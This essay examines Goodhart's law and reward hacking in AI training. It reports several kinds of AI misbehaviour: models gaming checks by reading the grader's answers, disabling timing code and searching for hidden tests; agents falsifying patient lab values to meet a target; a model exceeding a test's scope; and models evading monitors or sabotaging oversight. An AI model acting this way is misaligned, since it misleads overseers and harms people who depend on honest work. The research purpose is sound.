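Companies give AI systems objectives too, such as a score to maximize in training or a sales quota to meet at work. Insurers and schools sometimes raised their scores in whatever way took the least effort, and a capable AI system might do the same more thoroughly. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Any objective that someone can write down is a proxy for what they want.
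2. A more capable *optimizer* (a person, organization or program that searches for actions that raise a given quantity) finds cheaper ways to raise the proxy.
3. The cheapest ways are often not the ones the writer intended.
4. So greater capability can widen the gap between the score and the goal.

In the earlier clinic example, the real share of a score gain was m/(m + k), so greater AI capability lowers that share only if it helps more with gaming than with the intended work.

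### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Developers train language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For a coding task, the score may be the share of tests the code passes. Where no test exists, developers often use a *reward model*, a second AI model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

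*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract. Contracts between people almost never specify what to do in every situation, and law and social norms fill the gaps. A builder hired to renovate a kitchen knows not to knock down the neighbor's wall, even if the contract doesn't mention it. An AI system that maximizes a written reward doesn't have these laws and norms to guide it unless its developers supply them.

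A few objectives specify nearly everything people want from a task. The company that paid its staff per windshield got more windshields, and a computer that checks every step of a mathematical proof is very hard to fool, although someone still has to state the theorem correctly. But most of what people want from an assistant seems closer to good teaching, which is much harder to specify fully.

*HARVE* (2026) gave eight reward models pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit a likely weakness. The models failed to prefer the good answer in 16% to 32% of pairs. Size alone didn't fix this, since the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of alteration.

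### When more optimization makes the result worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of what happens when a program optimizes against such a model. Because human judgments are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true goal. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones.

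They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called *best-of-n*, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. The true score R follows

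best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α is the benefit of a little optimization, and β is how quickly more of it spoils the result. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.3:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
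| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these values, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking the best of 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with an experiment on up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so a better proxy could be optimized further before results got worse.

A better proxy also needs more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with

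√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more gain and may do harm. To double the useful K, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Computing power for optimization could easily grow faster than the supply of human judgments.

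### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a measure can fail when someone optimizes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Official score | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure contains noise, so top scores are partly luck | A school leads the table after a lucky year | The program picks an answer that the reward model happened to overrate |
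| Extremal | The measure follows the goal only within the usual range | A hospital gets almost no readmissions by turning patients away | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the model goes far past it |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal, although the two are correlated | A family fills its attic with unread books | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model adds words without information |
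| Adversarial | Someone with a different aim manipulates the measure | An insurer searches charts only for diagnoses that pay | A model rewrites the program that grades it |

Under the assumptions Gao and colleagues use, noise alone makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy but can't make the true score fall. They therefore attribute most of the decline in their curves to extremal effects, in which optimization pushed the answers beyond the kinds that the reward model had learned to score. They thought their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Most of the gaming by insurers and nursing homes was adversarial, so it provides evidence about deliberate manipulation, which these curves leave out.

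### When optimizing a proxy is harmless

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out when maximizing a proxy does harm. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They then ask whether, among only the options with the highest M, a higher M still goes with a higher G.

Whether a higher M keeps helping depends on how common very large discrepancies are. If both G and ξ follow a normal distribution, a higher M keeps helping, but by less and less. If ξ follows an exponential distribution and G has an upper limit, a higher M eventually stops helping but does no harm. If huge discrepancies are more common than hugely good outcomes, as in some power-law distributions, then among the top options a higher M goes with a lower G.

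In that last case, selecting less than the top half may already be counterproductive, even when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption and constructs a case where the largest discrepancies come with the worst outcomes, so maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. A mild version appeared in the clinic where nurses could either treat patients or repeat their readings.

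A hospital's coders can add only so many diagnoses before somebody objects, which limits how far the score can depart from what it is meant to measure. But a program that can edit its own grader can get a perfect score without doing any work. If the theory is right, greater capability is dangerous mainly because it gives systems options like this.

### Reward hacking since 2025

*Reward hacking* means getting a high training or task score in a way the AI system's designers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a very fast program. It wrote code that searched the running grader for the correct answer, which the grader had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the function that made the timing accurate.

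METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, perhaps because the model could see the whole scoring function for those tasks. On one task in the second set, o3 reward hacked in every run.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. The comparison is slightly biased in the people's favor, because they had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

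Anthropic reported a similar problem that year. The company acknowledged that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code to fit particular tests, partly because training had rewarded this, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). The paper also cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that rewarding a model for such tricks can lead to worse behavior elsewhere, including sabotage of code and of human oversight. Gaming by nursing homes has no obvious equivalent, since a nurse who adds a false diagnosis doesn't usually go on to sabotage unrelated work.

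The behavior hasn't gone away. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) gave leading coding models hard problems they hadn't seen before. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, recovered deleted files or scanned the disk for hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, where honest work was least likely to succeed. The study left out OpenAI's GPT models for technical reasons.

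### Agents with performance targets

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system or email. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 simulated workplaces in which an agent can't reach a performance target without breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. They published the benchmark in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026 with newer models.

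In one workplace, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One agent decided without evidence that these 25 results were probably data-entry errors and replaced them with lower numbers. Hospital managers whose scores are near a cut point face a similar temptation.

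Each workplace comes in two versions. One describes the target as desirable, and the other orders the agent to reach it. Four AI models judged the runs, and the table shows how often they found an intentional violation:

| Model (developer) | Target described | Target ordered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 16% | 17% | 16% |
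| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 25% | 18% | 21% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 28% | 23% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 23% | 35% | 29% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview (Alibaba) | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 30% | 38% | 34% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | 31% | 41% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 28% | 45% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 45% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | 43% | 45% | 44% |
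| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 56% | 69% | 63% |

The scenarios are artificial and offer no honest way to hit the target, so these rates don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. No person checked the AI judges' verdicts, although at least three of the four judges agreed in 96.5% of runs. The rates also varied widely between similar settings. Agents manipulated data in 67% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in under 5% when doing nearly the same analysis for a grant renewal.

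*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download, in November. Agents had to finish an office task that was impossible without breaking a rule, such as a requirement for two signatures on a payment. When the rule was in an internal document, agents broke it in 32.2% of runs, and in 43.6% when the researchers also told them not to stop until the work was done and sent them back whenever they stopped. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the rates were 4.7% without this pressure and 8.5% with it.

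When agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. Violation rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Many agents seem to treat the user's request as the score to raise and give little weight to anything else in the office, which is roughly what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield feared.

At least one such case has had effects outside a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, running with some safeguards turned off and access to the internet, to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

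### Does greater capability widen the gap?

The evidence on whether larger models overoptimize more is mixed. Gao and colleagues compared a language model with 1.2 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts, with one of 6 billion. The larger model didn't overoptimize more. The gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same, and its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. But they tested only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

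Li and colleagues compared newer models with their predecessors in nine product families. Violations fell in five families and rose in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 40% to 63% for Grok and from 6% to 21% for GPT.

Training on scored tasks has a more consistent effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that teaches step-by-step reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks, where much of the training takes place, and 43% on others. Some of the increase reflects capability, because a few of the earlier models got stuck before they reached the loophole. Giving a model more time to reason raised its rate only slightly, and every model gamed less on at least one task.

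*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a similar comparison, in which the rate of exploits rose from 0.6% to 13.9% after reinforcement learning, but does not infer that larger models generally hack more. That caution seems right, because how developers train a model appears to matter more than how capable it is. But the training that makes models more capable often also rewards shortcuts.

A more capable model may also stop cheating on a problem once it can solve it honestly, but its users will then probably give it harder problems. The damage also depends on what the model can do as well as how often it cheats. A rare violation by an agent with access to bank accounts can do more damage than frequent ones by a chatbot.

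### Regulatory remedies in AI training

Most of the remedies that regulators tried have a close counterpart in AI development.

The counterpart of an audit measure is a test that developers keep out of training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) derives a warning score from a fixed set of answers that pass the proxy but fail the real goal. Versions of a model that hacked in under 5% of cases but had a high warning score hacked in 37% of cases a little later in training. Versions that already hacked in 15% to 30% of cases but had a low warning score reached only 25%. A similar score for insurers would help a regulator identify which ones were about to start upcoding.

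But an audit measure loses its value when a reward depends on it, and developers are under constant pressure to train on whatever test a model fails. Models may also recognize the audit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues occasionally saw a model write that it might be in a test, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

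Bank supervisors put a floor under modeled capital so that a bank gains nothing from pushing its estimates lower. An AI developer can cap the KL divergence or stop training early. Both are blunter tools than the bank floor because they also stop real improvement. The developer also has to know roughly where the true score peaks, and nobody can observe the true score directly outside an experiment. Gao and colleagues add that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n for the same benefit, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence.

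For an AI system, the equivalent of removing self-reported inputs is putting the grader where the model can't read or change it. This carries over well and is easier than replacing a nursing home's staffing forms with payroll data. However, a reward model still has to judge what the model wrote, so the main input remains a kind of self-report. A model can also keep looking for answers after they are no longer available, whereas an insurer has every reason to stop looking for a diagnosis code that no longer raises its payments. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets the searches it recorded as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where answers leaked and kept using in one where they didn't.

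In the clinic example, the sensible response was to weaken the rewards, and the weight that worked best against gaming was lower than the one a statistician would choose from the data. In AI training, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, so the proxy counts for less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though they note that other settings might give a different result.

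Giving a trained model gentler instructions reduces rule-breaking somewhat. Across all of Li and colleagues' paired runs, agents broke rules in about 34% of cases when the prompt ordered them to reach the target and 29% when it only described the target. Giving models an honest alternative to faking a result can help more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a list of tasks that included one empty file. When the instructions allowed them to skip a task they couldn't do, models invented an answer in fewer than 3% of runs, except for Grok 4, which did so in 7%. The same approach worked less well for coding.

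Finally, developers can revise the score, either by fixing a faulty grader or by training a new reward model on fresh human judgments. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the true score by

βd log k.

Going from one round to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen, so each further gain of the same size takes more rounds. The estimate rests on the untested assumption that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh data also don't remove the part of the gap that comes from noise.

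METR recommends fixing the grader rather than punishing the model when a monitor catches it cheating. Punishment teaches a model not to cheat, but it also teaches it to avoid getting caught, and OpenAI has found that such training sometimes leads to subtler cheating. Medicare's auditors face the same problem when insurers respond to an audit by improving their paperwork.

### Objections to the comparison

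One objection is that companies optimize under restraints. Their employees can refuse instructions, courts can fine them, and a scandal can drive away customers. If insurers and hospitals gamed their scores this much despite these restraints, an AI system without them might game its objectives more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that developers build systems that can use norms and law to fill in what a contract leaves out, as people do.

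But these restraints often failed. Nurses, for example, added the false schizophrenia diagnoses themselves. An AI agent usually works inside a company that still has legal duties and a reputation, but this helps only if someone checks what the agent does. A model can also be more consistent than a workforce. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, though these covered only 40 scenarios, so its true failure rate could still be almost 9%. Even so, few hospitals could count on every employee to refuse every time. Consistency can be just as harmful when a model is badly trained, since every copy is likely to take the same shortcut.

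Developers can also revise an objective much faster than CMS can, which is probably the biggest difference between the two cases. The agency will have taken eight years to stop paying for unlinked chart reviews, whereas a developer can fix a faulty grader in an afternoon, without a comment period or a lawsuit. But the developer has to notice the fault first, and the fix doesn't reach models that people have already downloaded, such as gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't recall.

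Capable AI systems also help auditors. METR used an AI model to look for cheating in one set of runs. This monitor found two cases that a manual review of unusually high scores had missed, but it missed one that the review caught. METR did little to refine the monitor and expects that a much better one is possible. It also expects that as models improve, even experts will find it harder to tell a clever solution from a hack. Nobody has measured whether auditors or optimizers gain more from the same technology, which is the m and k question.

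The most hopeful objection is that a language model, unlike a statistical formula, may understand what a metric is for. It can recognize, for example, that the aim of a school is educated children rather than books. So far, this understanding hasn't been enough to prevent gaming. When Li and colleagues asked models to judge their own violations, the models recognized between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. Still, a developer can train a model to act on an intention it already understands, which no regulator could do with a formula. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which trick to avoid, invalid sales almost disappeared, but cheating on the coding tasks fell much less. Users would also rarely know which trick to name.
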